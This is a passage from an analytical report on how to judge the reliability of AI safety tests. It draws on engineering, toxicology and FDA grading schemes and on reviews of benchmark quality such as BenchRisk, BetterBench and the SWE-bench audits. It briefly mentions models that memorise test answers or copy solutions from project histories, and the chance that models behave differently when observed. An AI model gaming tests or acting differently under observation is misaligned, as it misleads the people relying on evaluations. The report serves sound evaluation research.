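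If a technology isn't ready, GAO advises the program manager in its guide to find a mature alternative, ask the users to relax their requirements, or keep working on the technology before moving on. Comanche's manager tried to get the requirements relaxed and was refused. The guide can't prevent such a refusal, because it isn't binding on the officials who set the requirements or the leaders who want the program to keep moving.

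### Whether the remedy works

There is little evidence on whether readiness assessments work. GAO describes readiness levels as reliable indicators of a technology's eventual success, but the study it cites for this is its own, from 1999, and has outcomes for only four products. The experts who helped write GAO's guide agreed that assessments bring many benefits. Their experience is some evidence, but most of them already used or studied the method, and GAO also acknowledges that some agencies had played down readiness assessments or questioned their value.

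GAO gives one encouraging example, a Navy programme for a pod that jams enemy radar. Two contractors built demonstration prototypes, and in July 2019 an independent Navy team assessed both designs using the contractors' assessments and other data. The team concluded that the technology was available, and the programme proposed to go ahead on the fast track. Assessments ought to work this way, but GAO published the guide only six months later, too soon to know whether the team was right.

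Olechowski and colleagues report that, in a study of 62 defence programmes, those whose technologies had reached level 7 by the start of system development finished practically on time and on budget. In the others, development costs grew by 32% on average and schedules slipped by 20 months. But they also report that Azizian, Sarkani and Mazzuchi found no significant correlation between holding a formal assessment and either a programme's performance or the quality of the system.

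Both findings could be true, because having mature technology is different from assessing its maturity. The repeated assessments of Future Combat Systems mostly recorded how far behind it was. But the missing correlation is weak evidence against assessments. Officials may order them more often for difficult programmes, which would hide any benefit. Azizian and colleagues were also writing years before GAO's guide, so few of the assessments they studied would have followed its steps exactly.

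GAO audited Future Combat Systems so closely because people already considered it risky, so case reports like this can't settle the question. They show in detail how a rating can go wrong, but not how often, because nobody audits a generous rating for a technology that turned out fine. They also don't show how many programmes succeeded despite starting with immature technology. To test the guide, GAO would need to compare programmes that followed it with similar ones that didn't, preferably choosing both groups before anyone knew the outcomes.

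## Scales that grade tests and models in other fields

Readiness levels grade equipment, but a safety test produces evidence about something other than itself. Engineers who rely on computer simulations, toxicologists who want to replace animal studies and the US Food and Drug Administration have all had to decide when they can trust tools that produce such evidence. Their grading schemes are closer precedents for grading AI safety tests than NASA's nine levels.

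### Columbia and the Crater model

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. In an executive summary reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) traced the loss to a piece of insulating foam. It came off the fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and broke through the heat shield on the front edge of the left wing.

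Engineers saw the strike on film the day after launch and had about two weeks to work out whether it mattered. They used Crater, a model that estimated how deeply debris would dig into the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Its developers had calibrated it on small pieces of debris, and the foam was up to 640 times their volume. The front edge of the wing was also made of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the board, said at a press briefing published by SpaceRef that there had been very little discussion of damage to it.

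Crater predicted that the foam would dig deeper than the full thickness of the tile. Engineers discounted this because Crater had overestimated damage in tests with small debris and did not account for the denser layer at the bottom of each tile. The adjustment might have been fair for small debris, but nobody had checked it for anything as large as the foam. When people use a model so far outside its tested range, they can easily accept a comforting answer or explain away an alarming one.

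The board later found that NASA's tools for judging debris damage, including Crater, were inadequate, according to its findings in Spaceflight Now.

### Sandia's six elements

The United States stopped test explosions of nuclear weapons in 1992, so by 2007 its nuclear weapons laboratories, including Sandia National Laboratories, relied heavily on simulation. *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano, 2007) sets out a way to grade the work behind a simulation.

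They had looked at technology readiness levels and several other scales first. They complained mainly that these scales were hard to interpret, because people couldn't tell whether a grade described the work behind a simulation or the quality of its results.

The Sandia model grades each of six elements from 0 to 3. The table includes Oberkampf and colleagues' example of the levels a project has achieved and the levels it needs.

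| Element | What assessors ask | Achieved | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | How much have analysts simplified the object? | 1 | 2 |
| Physics | Do the equations come from physics or from fitting data? | 2 | 2 |
| Code verification | Are software errors corrupting the results? | 1 | 1 |
| Solution verification | Are numerical or human errors corrupting the results? | 0 | 2 |
| Validation | How carefully has anyone compared the results with experiments? | 1 | 2 |
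| Uncertainty | How thoroughly have analysts traced the uncertainties? | 0 | 3 |

Level 0 relies on individual judgement. Level 1 requires some informal assessment, level 2 some formal assessment and peer review, and level 3 formal assessment with independent review of essentially everything. Even these definitions leave room for argument, since the report's summary describes the level 2 reviewers as external and its main text describes them as internal.

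A project at level 1 for validation has compared its simulation with experiments that aren't directly relevant to the intended use. At level 3, analysts have compared all the important results with experiments under very similar conditions, and have made most of their predictions for the larger, combined experiments before seeing the outcomes. Crater would presumably have scored at most 1 for the foam strike, however well it had done on small debris.

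The grades for validation and uncertainty also can't be more than two levels above the lower of the two verification grades. In the example, solution verification is at 0, so validation couldn't be higher than 2 even if the comparisons with experiments were excellent. If numerical errors are large, a simulation may agree with an experiment only because its errors cancel out.

Oberkampf and colleagues found that people often took a higher maturity grade to mean a more accurate simulation. They illustrate the difference between maturity and accuracy with an imaginary component whose welds vary in strength. Analysts run the simulation several times with different weld strengths, and the results vary a lot. The uncertainty grade rises from 0 to 1. The predictions are no more accurate, but their user now knows about a weakness that already existed.

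The model's grades also don't establish whether a simulation is good enough. Assessors grade the work first, and then somebody compares the grades with what the project needs. Oberkampf and colleagues wanted to separate these steps because they thought assessors would be more objective if they weren't thinking about the required level. That may be optimistic when the assessors work on the project and already know the requirement.

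They strongly advise against combining the six grades, which they compare to estimating a chain's strength by averaging the strength of its links. But they had seen managers demand a single number, so they suggest always reporting the lowest, average and highest grades together. For an imaginary system with four parts, these are 0.0, 1.1 and 2.0. The average suggests modest progress, but the 0.0 shows that nobody has properly checked at least one aspect of the system.

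Sandia has used the model mainly for simulations of nuclear weapons, according to Hills, Witkowski and colleagues in *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model*. They describe it as a tool for drawing out expert opinion. Swiler and Knupp, in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)*, call it a communication tool and insist that the grades come with a discussion of the evidence. In their early trials, Oberkampf and colleagues thought one of its main benefits was starting conversations that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Their account is believable and such conversations are useful, but this isn't evidence that projects with higher grades made better predictions.

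### NASA's credibility scale

After the Columbia accident, NASA began writing a standard for simulations in 2005 and issued the permanent version, NASA-STD-7009, in July 2008. The chief engineer wanted the standard to include a way to assess simulations used in decisions that affect human safety or a mission's success. Babula, Bertch and colleagues describe the resulting scale in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*.

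NASA's scale has eight factors, each graded from 0 to 4. Two of them, verification and validation, are close to Sandia's. Three more cover the quality of the input data, the uncertainty in the results, and how sensitive the results are to changes in the inputs. The last three are the simulation's record of earlier use, the management of the work, and the qualifications of the staff. The overall score is the lowest of the eight. Earlier drafts used a weighted average, which NASA replaced during the final review.

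Peer review can raise or lower the scores on the first five factors, but it can't count for more than 30% of any of them. A simulation with no evidence and a perfect review would therefore score only 1.2 out of 4 (0.3 × 4) on each.

Babula and colleagues tried the scale on a simulation of how the James Webb Space Telescope would vibrate in orbit. Seven of the eight factors scored between 2.3 and 4.0, but verification got 1.3, which became the overall score even though the average was 2.9. Verification scored low because the team had used a commercial program and hadn't asked the vendor for records of its software tests, which the vendor might have refused to share. The same program got 4.0 for its record of use because engineers across the space industry had relied on it for years.

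The 1.3 is a reasonable grade given the evidence the team lacked, but someone who saw only that number might think the simulation was bad. A grade can also easily include a forecast. Babula and colleagues scored the telescope simulation as it would stand just before launch, assuming that all the planned tests and reviews went well, and openly presented this as a planning exercise. Oberkampf and colleagues wanted grades to describe only completed work, and the Army's Future Combat Systems had shown the risk of officials accepting a forecast instead.

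Under the 2008 standard, a decision maker receives the score along with the best estimate, its uncertainty and any caveats, such as a warning that this use of the model violates its assumptions. In Columbia's case, the caveat that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in the tests would probably have been more useful than the score, because a manager could understand it without a scale.

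The scale was hard to apply to simulations built from several models. The team wanted to score two larger simulations of the telescope's pointing, but found this so difficult that it scored only the vibration model used in both. When Babula and colleagues wrote, NASA also had no experience of using the scale on a real programme. They add that scales of this kind had been little used in general and that experts didn't agree on them.

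NASA's current *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) separates the assessment of a simulation's capability, including its verification and validation, from the assessment of its results in a particular use. An established simulation could presumably keep its capability grades while each new use was assessed afresh. Crater might then have had respectable grades for small debris and poor ones for the foam. NASA highly recommends the standard for critical decisions, but it is compulsory only where a programme or office requires it.

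### Tests for chemicals that harm the developing brain

Some chemicals, such as lead and methylmercury, damage the developing brain. Toxicologists have traditionally tested for this harm in rats, but the studies are slow and expensive, and they have covered only about 120 substances. Researchers have therefore developed cheaper tests that use cells or zebrafish embryos. Many of these tests have never had a formal validation study, so regulators need another way to decide when to rely on them.

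Bal-Price, Hogberg and colleagues (2018) propose 13 groups of criteria in *Recommendation on test readiness criteria for new approach methods (NAM) in toxicology*. The criteria came out of a workshop of academics, industry scientists and regulators, and are divided into three phases. Phase I covers the basics, including the cells, documentation and controls. Phase II includes whether other laboratories can reproduce the results and whether the test has a prediction model, which is a stated rule for turning a measurement into a verdict such as "harmful". Phase III covers using the test to screen large numbers of chemicals.

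Assessors give points for each item, usually up to one, and convert the total for each phase into a letter from A (largely ready) to D (not ready at all). Under the criteria, developers should try the test on at least three chemicals that ought to produce the effect it is meant to detect and at least five that ought not to. They also need chemicals that kill cells without causing that effect. Dead cells don't move, so a test of whether a chemical stops cells from migrating would otherwise flag any strong poison.

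Bal-Price and colleagues scored 17 tests. Eight got an overall A or A−, six a B+ or B, one a C+ and two a D+. One of the D+ grades went to a group of tests that use nerve cells grown from human stem cells. The cells were promising, but few of the laboratories had tried more than one chemical on them.

A test of migrating cells shows why the phases get separate grades. Researchers grow the cells around a silicone stopper, remove it, and measure how many living cells have moved into the gap after 48 hours. The test got an A for phases I and III. It got a B for phase II, partly because nobody had shown that it worked in another laboratory. Bal-Price and colleagues conclude that the test is ready for choosing which chemicals to study next but not for a regulator's assessment of risk.

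The scoring has some weaknesses. A test of how stem cells turn into early nerve cells got a B for phase II. The stated reasons were that nobody had transferred it to another laboratory and that its prediction model was unfinished. A test of how quickly early nerve cells multiply had the same two gaps but got an A. Points are added within a phase, so other strengths can make up for a missing replication. Items that don't apply to a test automatically get full marks. Several of the scorers had helped develop the tests they were scoring. The scorers call the scores preliminary and note that they relied on published information, which may have been incomplete.

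Researchers have since combined ten tests of this kind into a battery. In April 2024, specialists were still discussing what it would take for regulators to use it.

### A biomarker and its context of use

A biomarker is a measurable sign of something happening in the body, such as a protein in the blood or the size of an organ. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can qualify a biomarker for a stated context of use. Any drug company can then rely on it for that purpose without justifying it again.

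Applicants who want the FDA to qualify a biomarker first submit a letter of intent, then a plan for gathering evidence, and finally the full evidence. The FDA considers how reliably people can measure the biomarker, how well it tracks what it is supposed to track, and how much harm would follow if it were wrong. The agency then either qualifies the biomarker for the stated use or doesn't, without assigning a level or total score. It can later change or withdraw the decision.

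Total kidney volume is a good example. In polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition, cysts slowly enlarge the kidneys, and many patients' kidneys eventually fail. Kidney function can stay close to normal for decades while the cysts grow, so a trial lasting a few years may include many patients who wouldn't have got noticeably worse even without treatment. A group of researchers, companies and patient organisations claimed that total kidney volume could identify the patients likely to decline sooner, and supported the claim with records of more than 2,000 patients.

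The FDA agreed in 2016, but only to let companies use kidney volume at the start of a trial, along with age and current kidney function, to select patients at high risk of a 30% fall in kidney function. The agency did not qualify kidney volume for showing that a drug works.

That difference mattered in the approval of tolvaptan, a drug for the same disease. In a three-year trial, patients' kidneys grew by 2.8% a year on the drug and 5.5% a year on a placebo. But the FDA declined to approve it in 2013 because it had not accepted slower growth as proof of preserved kidney function, and because it was concerned about missing data and liver injuries. It approved tolvaptan in 2018, after a second trial measured kidney function directly and found a slower decline.

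A company wastes money on a badly designed trial if kidney volume is a poor guide to which patients will get worse. But if it is a poor guide to whether a drug works, patients may risk liver damage from a drug that doesn't help them.

This approach is demanding. The FDA qualified only eight biomarkers or panels of biomarkers between 2008 and 2018.

### How the schemes treat a weakness

All four schemes use several kinds of evidence and take the intended use into account. They differ most in what happens when one kind of evidence is weak. In NASA's 2008 scale, one bad factor determines the overall score. In the toxicology scheme, good marks elsewhere in the phase can hide a weak one. Sandia's scheme keeps the six grades separate and adds a cap where weakness in one kind of evidence undermines another.

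Sandia's approach seems the best of these for safety tests. The telescope example shows that taking the lowest score can make a missing document look like a broken simulation. A cap, like those in Vasquez and colleagues' scale for AI projects, comes with a reason that readers can dispute.

The role of outsiders also varies. Sandia asks people who know the work well to fill in the grades, but a project can't reach level 3 without independent review. NASA limits the weight of reviewers' opinions. The toxicologists give a point for replication in another laboratory but none for having outsiders assign the scores. Only the FDA's scheme gives the decision to someone who didn't build the instrument and can reject it. A drug company also needs the agency's approval to sell its product, so it has a strong reason to produce the evidence. An AI developer that grades its own safety tests doesn't have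 to convince anyone comparable.

### What AI safety tests could borrow

AI developers could easily copy the practice of separating required grades from achieved ones. Before testing a model's biological weapons capabilities, a developer could state how much evidence on elicitation, scoring and realism the test would need to support a release. Assessors could then grade the test against those requirements and show any shortfall. They could still grade too generously, but it would be harder for the developer to quietly lower the requirements after seeing the grades.

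An assessor could also reasonably cap a test's grade for validity until its scoring is more reliable. Suppose the graders of a virology test often disagree about the same answer. The test's scores for three or four models might still match the results of a trial with novices, but that could easily be luck.

The toxicologists' controls may be even more useful, because they would help testers interpret a low score. In a hacking test, testers could give the model harmless tasks that need the same tools and number of steps. If it fails those as well, its low score on the hacking tasks is weak evidence about its hacking skill, just as a dish of dead cells is weak evidence about migration. Testers could also check that a model trained on the relevant skill passes and that a much weaker model fails.

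None of this requires a new theory of AI, and another team with access to the model and the tasks could repeat most of it.

### What AI lacks

Kidneys work much the same way from decade to decade, so the FDA could use records of patients whom doctors had followed for years. AI developers replace their models within months, and a new leading model is often more capable than any model used to check the test. Running an old test on it is a bit like using Crater on the foam. The test may still work, but the earlier checks don't cover models that capable, which are the ones that matter most.

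Engineers can sometimes extrapolate safely because they understand the physics. Sandia's top level for physics allows extrapolation only from well-understood and well-accepted physical principles. AI testers can extend a trend in past scores, but they have no comparable principles for predicting when the trend will break. In *Evaluation and Demonstration of Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification (PCMQ) Method*, Lane, Gorman and colleagues suggest that expert judgement of a nuclear engineering simulation may be enough for well-established uses but not for the first of a new kind of reactor. The same limit may apply to AI, since every leading model is arguably the first of its kind in some respect.

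Toxicologists also have reference cases. Children's exposure to lead and methylmercury has shown that both harm developing brains. *Reference compounds for alternative test methods to indicate developmental neurotoxicity (DNT) potential* (Aschner, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2016) lists examples of such chemicals and gives criteria for choosing them. Nobody has a similar list of dangerous AI models, and models trained on a harmless stand-in skill can only partly substitute for one.

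The difference is partly a matter of degree. The rat studies that toxicologists might use as a standard give variable results, even for chemicals with known effects, so a cell test could disagree with them and still be right. A readiness scheme like the toxicologists' could also work fairly well for common kinds of AI misbehaviour, such as cheating, because testers have real examples of those.

None of these schemes has a criterion for whether a test subject might behave differently because it is being observed. Cells have the further advantage that observation doesn't prompt them to change how they migrate.

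## What reviews of AI benchmarks have found

Companies and governments already base release decisions partly on benchmarks and other safety tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the quality of benchmarks varies significantly and their validity can be difficult to judge. Several research teams have tried to judge them, mostly by comparing what a benchmark's developers have published about it with a list of good practices or known faults. This costs far less than a trial with novices, so teams can do it for dozens or hundreds of tests.

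### How BenchRisk works

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a rating scheme called BenchRisk. It is meant for people who want to judge from a benchmark score whether a model is safe to use. A failure mode is any way the benchmark could mislead them. McGregor and colleagues reviewed 26 benchmarks and collected 57 failure modes and 196 mitigations, which are steps a benchmark's developers can take against those failures.

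Each failure mode belongs to one of five dimensions:

- Correctness: are the scores biased?
- Consistency: do they vary too much by chance?
- Comprehensiveness: do the questions cover what the benchmark claims to cover?
- Intelligibility: will users understand the results?
- Longevity: will the benchmark stay useful over time?

McGregor and colleagues call all of this "reliability". Their term covers much more than getting the same result twice, including a good deal of what measurement specialists would call validity.

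Each failure mode has a severity between 0 and 1 and a likelihood that starts at 1.0, the worst case. Its risk is the severity multiplied by the likelihood. Each mitigation removes a set fraction of the severity, the likelihood or both, and the benchmark earns points for the risk removed. Two mitigations that each halve the likelihood leave a quarter of it.

For example, developers may be able to run a benchmark as often as they like, which lets them keep adjusting a model until it scores well. This failure mode has a severity of 0.8 and an initial likelihood of 1.0, so the initial risk is 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, restricts such runs, which cuts the likelihood to 0.3 and the risk to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. AILuminate therefore gets 0.56 points, the difference between the two risks. WinoGrande, a public test of language understanding, gets no points because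 it doesn't restrict runs.

McGregor and colleagues add up the points in each dimension and rescale them so that a score of 100 means the developers have removed all known risk. The table gives five of the 26 results. ARC-AGI-Private is a set of secret puzzles used in competitions, BBQ tests for social bias, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility | Mean | Minimum |
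|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 | 51 |
| ARC-AGI-Private | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 | 61 | 44 |
| BBQ | 0 | 66 | 51 | 81 | 47 | 49 | 0 |
| GPQA | 5 | 70 | 42 | 36 | 60 | 43 | 5 |
| MMLU | 11 | 36 | 50 | 62 | 39 | 40 | 11 |

BBQ matches AILuminate on comprehensiveness and consistency. Its minimum score of 0 comes from longevity, which was the lowest dimension for 21 of the 26 benchmarks. McGregor and colleagues attribute this to publishing pressure rather than carelessness. Most of the benchmarks came from academics, who are under pressure to publish their data so that others can reproduce the results. Once the questions and answers are public, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. The toxicologists' scheme could reward a cell test for working in another laboratory because publishing the test doesn't change how the cells respond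 to it.

The 0 is a warning to anyone who wants to rely on BBQ years after its release, though it doesn't imply that BBQ was a bad test when it came out. A reader who saw only BBQ's mean of 49 would miss that warning.

### How far to trust the scores

Five of BenchRisk's co-authors graded BBQ separately. All five agreed on 117 of the 196 mitigations, one disagreed with the rest on 33, and they split three to two on 46. Fleiss' kappa was 0.53, usually called moderate agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The graders had helped build the scheme, so people who hadn't might well agree less. The published scores are probably more consistent than these separate grades, because two reviewers discussed each benchmark until they agreed.

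A bigger problem is that experts asserted the severities and the effect of each mitigation. Restricting access to AILuminate earns 0.56 points on the assumption that it cuts the likelihood by 70%. If it cut the likelihood by half, it would earn 0.4 points, and McGregor and colleagues offer no measurements to support one figure over the other. The usual objection to averaging levels also applies to adding and averaging these points.

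McGregor and colleagues disclose that some of them had also worked on AILuminate, BBQ and an earlier MLCommons benchmark. AILuminate came first by 13 points. It may deserve that rank, since MLCommons designed it for real decisions and keeps its automated grader secret. But the team also examined those three benchmarks first and drew many of the failure modes and mitigations on its list from them. They admit that starting there probably biased the list, partly in favour of the early benchmarks and partly against them.

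The reviewers plan to replace their own scores with ones that developers give themselves, without requiring evidence. They argue that developers know private details, and that a developer's published paper is no better evidence than the developer's direct answer. That's true if nobody checks either one, but outsiders can at least look for contradictions in a paper. A developer who wants customers to rely on a benchmark also has much the same motive to score generously as the missile contractors who rated their own technologies. Self-scoring may well reduce honest mistakes but make generous answers more common.

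### BetterBench gives different answers

In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) scored 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices drawn from the literature and from interviews with policymakers, developers, researchers and users. A benchmark gets 15 points for fully following a practice, 10 for partly following it, 5 for mentioning it without following it, and 0 otherwise. Reuel and colleagues consider an average of 10 reasonably good.

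MMLU, the academic exam that Kwa combined with further training as an example of level 7, scored lowest at 5.5, while GPQA scored 11.0. Leading model developers were reporting results on both without mentioning the difference in quality. Fourteen of the 24 benchmarks had neither repeated runs nor an estimate of uncertainty, so a reader couldn't tell whether a small gap between two models was real. The developers of 17 benchmarks hadn't supplied an easy way to reproduce the original results.

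BetterBench therefore puts GPQA far ahead of MMLU, but their mean BenchRisk scores are 43 and 40. McGregor and colleagues found no significant relationship between the two schemes' scores. There may still be one, because even if all 24 of BetterBench's original benchmarks had been in both sets, a correlation below about 0.4 wouldn't have reached significance. But two measures of the same quality should correlate more strongly than that.

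BetterBench and BenchRisk probably rate benchmarks differently because they measure different qualities. BetterBench gives higher scores when developers make their test data accessible, while BenchRisk gives lower scores for some of the same openness because it makes cheating easier. An open benchmark is better for a researcher who wants to check a result, but a company choosing a model to buy might reasonably prefer one with secret test data.

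Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme weights all criteria equally, so explanatory comments in the code count as much as reporting statistical significance. Developers could raise a score by meeting the easiest criteria first. The researchers also left out whether a benchmark measures the ability it's named after, because experts in each subject would have to judge that.

### What safety benchmarks cover

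Yu and colleagues reviewed the coverage of 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 of them, or 81%, test only for risks defined in advance, typically with fixed prompts. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that people already anticipate, and only two look for behaviour that nobody foresaw.

A narrow test is sometimes appropriate. A developer with a threshold for biological weapons, for example, needs a test of that particular risk. It becomes a problem when someone concludes from a dozen such tests that a model is safe in general. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks come with an explicit account of what they fail to measure.

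Yu and colleagues also found that 166 benchmarks, or 79%, rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. By that measure, a model that responds to 2% of prompts with offensive jokes gets the same score as one that responds to 2% with working instructions for a nerve agent. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between levels of harm, and just 14 of those come with a principled reason for where the levels fall.

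A failure rate also doesn't measure how often the tested situation arises in use. If a model answers 5% of harmful requests, and one request in 1,000 is harmful, it will give 50 harmful answers per million requests. On a service where only one request in 10,000 is harmful, the same model will give five. Yu and colleagues calculate that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in implied risk once real-world frequencies are included.

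Their worked example is AIR 2024, a benchmark based on eight government regulations and 16 company policies. They praise its coverage and the check of its automated grader against humans, which showed high agreement (a kappa of 0.86). But the benchmark consists of single questions and answers, as do 68% of the benchmarks in the review, so it can't measure whether a user could get a model to comply by persisting over a long conversation. Its developers also report an 89% refusal rate without a margin of error.

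Yu and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks are inadequate grounds for claiming that a model is safe to deploy. That seems right when benchmarks are the only evidence, but it applies less to a release that also relies on trials with people and tested safeguards.

### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim to

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used 29 expert reviewers to examine the construct validity of 445 benchmarks of all kinds. Construct validity is how well a score supports claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

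The developers of 53.4% of the benchmarks presented some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Even a suggestion that the design better captured what users want could count as evidence. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. This was often true of benchmarks for alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend), because they cover qualities such as "harmlessness".

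One of their examples shows how a test can mislead even when every question is sound. Some benchmarks reuse problems from AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators, so its setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Language models have more trouble with large numbers, so a good score on these problems wouldn't predict how a model does on problems with harder arithmetic. A safety test built from textbook laboratory problems could mislead in the same way, because textbook problems tend to leave out complications such as contaminated samples and missing labels.

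A second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, and agreement was again only moderate (0.524 on a different version of kappa), so the percentages are rough. The review also covers only papers from leading academic conferences, which leaves out tests that companies build and use without peer review. Those tests may be better or worse, but developers often rely on them for release decisions.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its standing

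A test's good grade can also become outdated. The test may become contaminated, meaning that a model's training data includes the test's questions or answers, or saturated, meaning that many models score near the top and the test no longer separates them well. Both happened to SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software faults that METR checked against the views of project maintainers.

OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to repair an earlier benchmark. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. According to the research group Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 developers took part, and Epoch AI had estimated the remaining error rate at 5–10%. Anyone grading the benchmark from its documents in 2024 would have had good reason to rate the review of its problems highly.

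In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers had examined each of the 138 problems that one of its models couldn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. Often the automated tests required a detail that the problem description didn't mention. One problem, for example, required a function with a particular name that models had no way of knowing.

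The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model had struggled with, which are more likely to be faulty. Even if the other 362 problems are perfect, about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, are faulty, which is well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate. If no model could solve those 82 fairly, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and faulty problems would account for most of the 19 points between the best reported score, 80.9%, and 100%.

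OpenAI also checked one of its own models and one each from Anthropic and Google for contamination. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number. A score of 80% could therefore be too low because of faulty tests or too high because of memorised answers.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The best pass rate had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the top-scoring model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. Some tests were too weak to catch an incomplete fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test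 is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

These are coding tests, but OpenAI also uses its tracking of coding ability in safety decisions. The effect of contamination depends on what a safety test measures. Memorised answers raise the score in a test of dangerous knowledge and may cause a false alarm, but in a test of bias or refusals they make the model look safer than it is, which is more worrying. Saturation mainly harms tests of ability, because a model that gets nearly everything right could be slightly or far more capable than the test can show.

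Keeping a benchmark's questions secret helps, though only for a while. ARC-AGI-Private had the second-highest longevity score in BenchRisk, but its developers suspect that about 10,000 evaluations over four years of competitions let entrants fit their systems to questions that stayed private.

### Faults that only appear when somebody runs the test

A benchmark's documentation can also fail to describe the test that people actually run. For *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran eight cybersecurity benchmarks on ten models and compared the published descriptions with the code. They looked at nine settings for each benchmark, including the prompt, the length limit on answers and the rule for finding the answer in a model's output. They couldn't reproduce 44 of the 72 settings from the documentation alone.

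One benchmark, SecEval, limited answers to five tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The service that ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so every request failed. The scoring program then searched the error messages for answers, and a few letters happened to match, so the model scored 0.3%. With the limit raised to 16, it scored 81.4%.

In another benchmark, the scoring program ignored any answer it couldn't read. It could read only two of the 1,000 answers from Google's Gemma-4, and both were right, so the model scored 100%. It would have scored 0.2% if the unreadable answers had been counted as wrong. Under Berriche and colleagues' standardised settings, it scored 70.9%.

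Most people would be suspicious if a leading model scored 0.3%. If a similar fault lowered a score from 80% to 45%, the result would be much easier to believe, and in a test of hacking ability it would also suit a developer hoping to release the model. When Berriche and colleagues standardised the settings, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. They note that other settings would also be defensible.

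Checking a test doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the check can also be faulty. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) studied a common type of check in which auditors alter the questions. The score should stay about the same if they change only the layout or wording, but on many tests it should move if they change the meaning.

In one of their own checks, the program relabeled the answer choices but never passed the new labels to the part that questioned the model. The model saw the original question twice, so an unchanged score would misleadingly look like evidence of a very stable benchmark.

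Another fault reversed the conclusion drawn from CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark that gives a model two sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. The program had marked the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so a score of 0.99 for the model Mistral, which looked like near-perfect fairness, meant that it had picked the stereotype almost every time.

Li and colleagues describe seven faults, one of which they introduced themselves while repairing another. They noticed it only when they inspected the raw probabilities behind the scores. Their study was small, covering two models and five benchmarks. None of the ten model-benchmark combinations could have reached their "confirmatory" status, because two of the six required checks were still only proposals. The study shows that such faults happen in practice, but not how common they are.

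### What reading the documents can establish

Document review is a good way to reject a test. No experiment is needed if the developers haven't said what they are measuring, or have published the answers to a test that will be used to decide a release next year. Document review can also show which tests deserve a closer look, and that may be the best use of BenchRisk and BetterBench.

A favourable review shows only that the developers followed certain practices, or said they did, when they wrote the documents. GPT-5.4's 0.3% depended on how one company's service handled short answers, and the benchmark's developers may never have known about this. Both schemes also give a benchmark a single set of scores whatever decision it will inform, so neither can show that the benchmark suits a particular decision. Reuel and colleagues state that their assessment isn't sufficient for that.

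Learning more requires running the test, reading a sample of the answers and investigating the surprising ones, which used to be too slow to do routinely. For the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI had AI agents run the tests and inspect the models' attempts, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process identified 200 broken tasks, while engineers working in parallel identified 249. Agents can therefore do much of the work, but a developer who relied on them would probably still miss some faults.

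## What experiments show about tests that stop working

The broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken from the start, and OpenAI found them by checking more closely. A sound test can also stop working because the models change, even if the test stays the same. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show how this happens and how quickly.

### Right once and right every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

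The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants, they averaged 85.8%. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got 92.4%. All five scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so they were able to answer every question but didn't do so reliably. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient score and the strict one ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

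Simple arithmetic may explain much of the drop for the best models. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get four in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The arithmetic still matters for safety tests, because a model with an independent 97% chance of refusing each dangerous request has about a 5% chance of refusing a hundred in a row (0.97¹⁰⁰). In a test of dangerous abilities, the lenient score is more relevant because an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success.

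Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models available in the spring of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the 85.8% isn't an error rate for everyday use. Ordinary easy questions would presumably produce a smaller gap.

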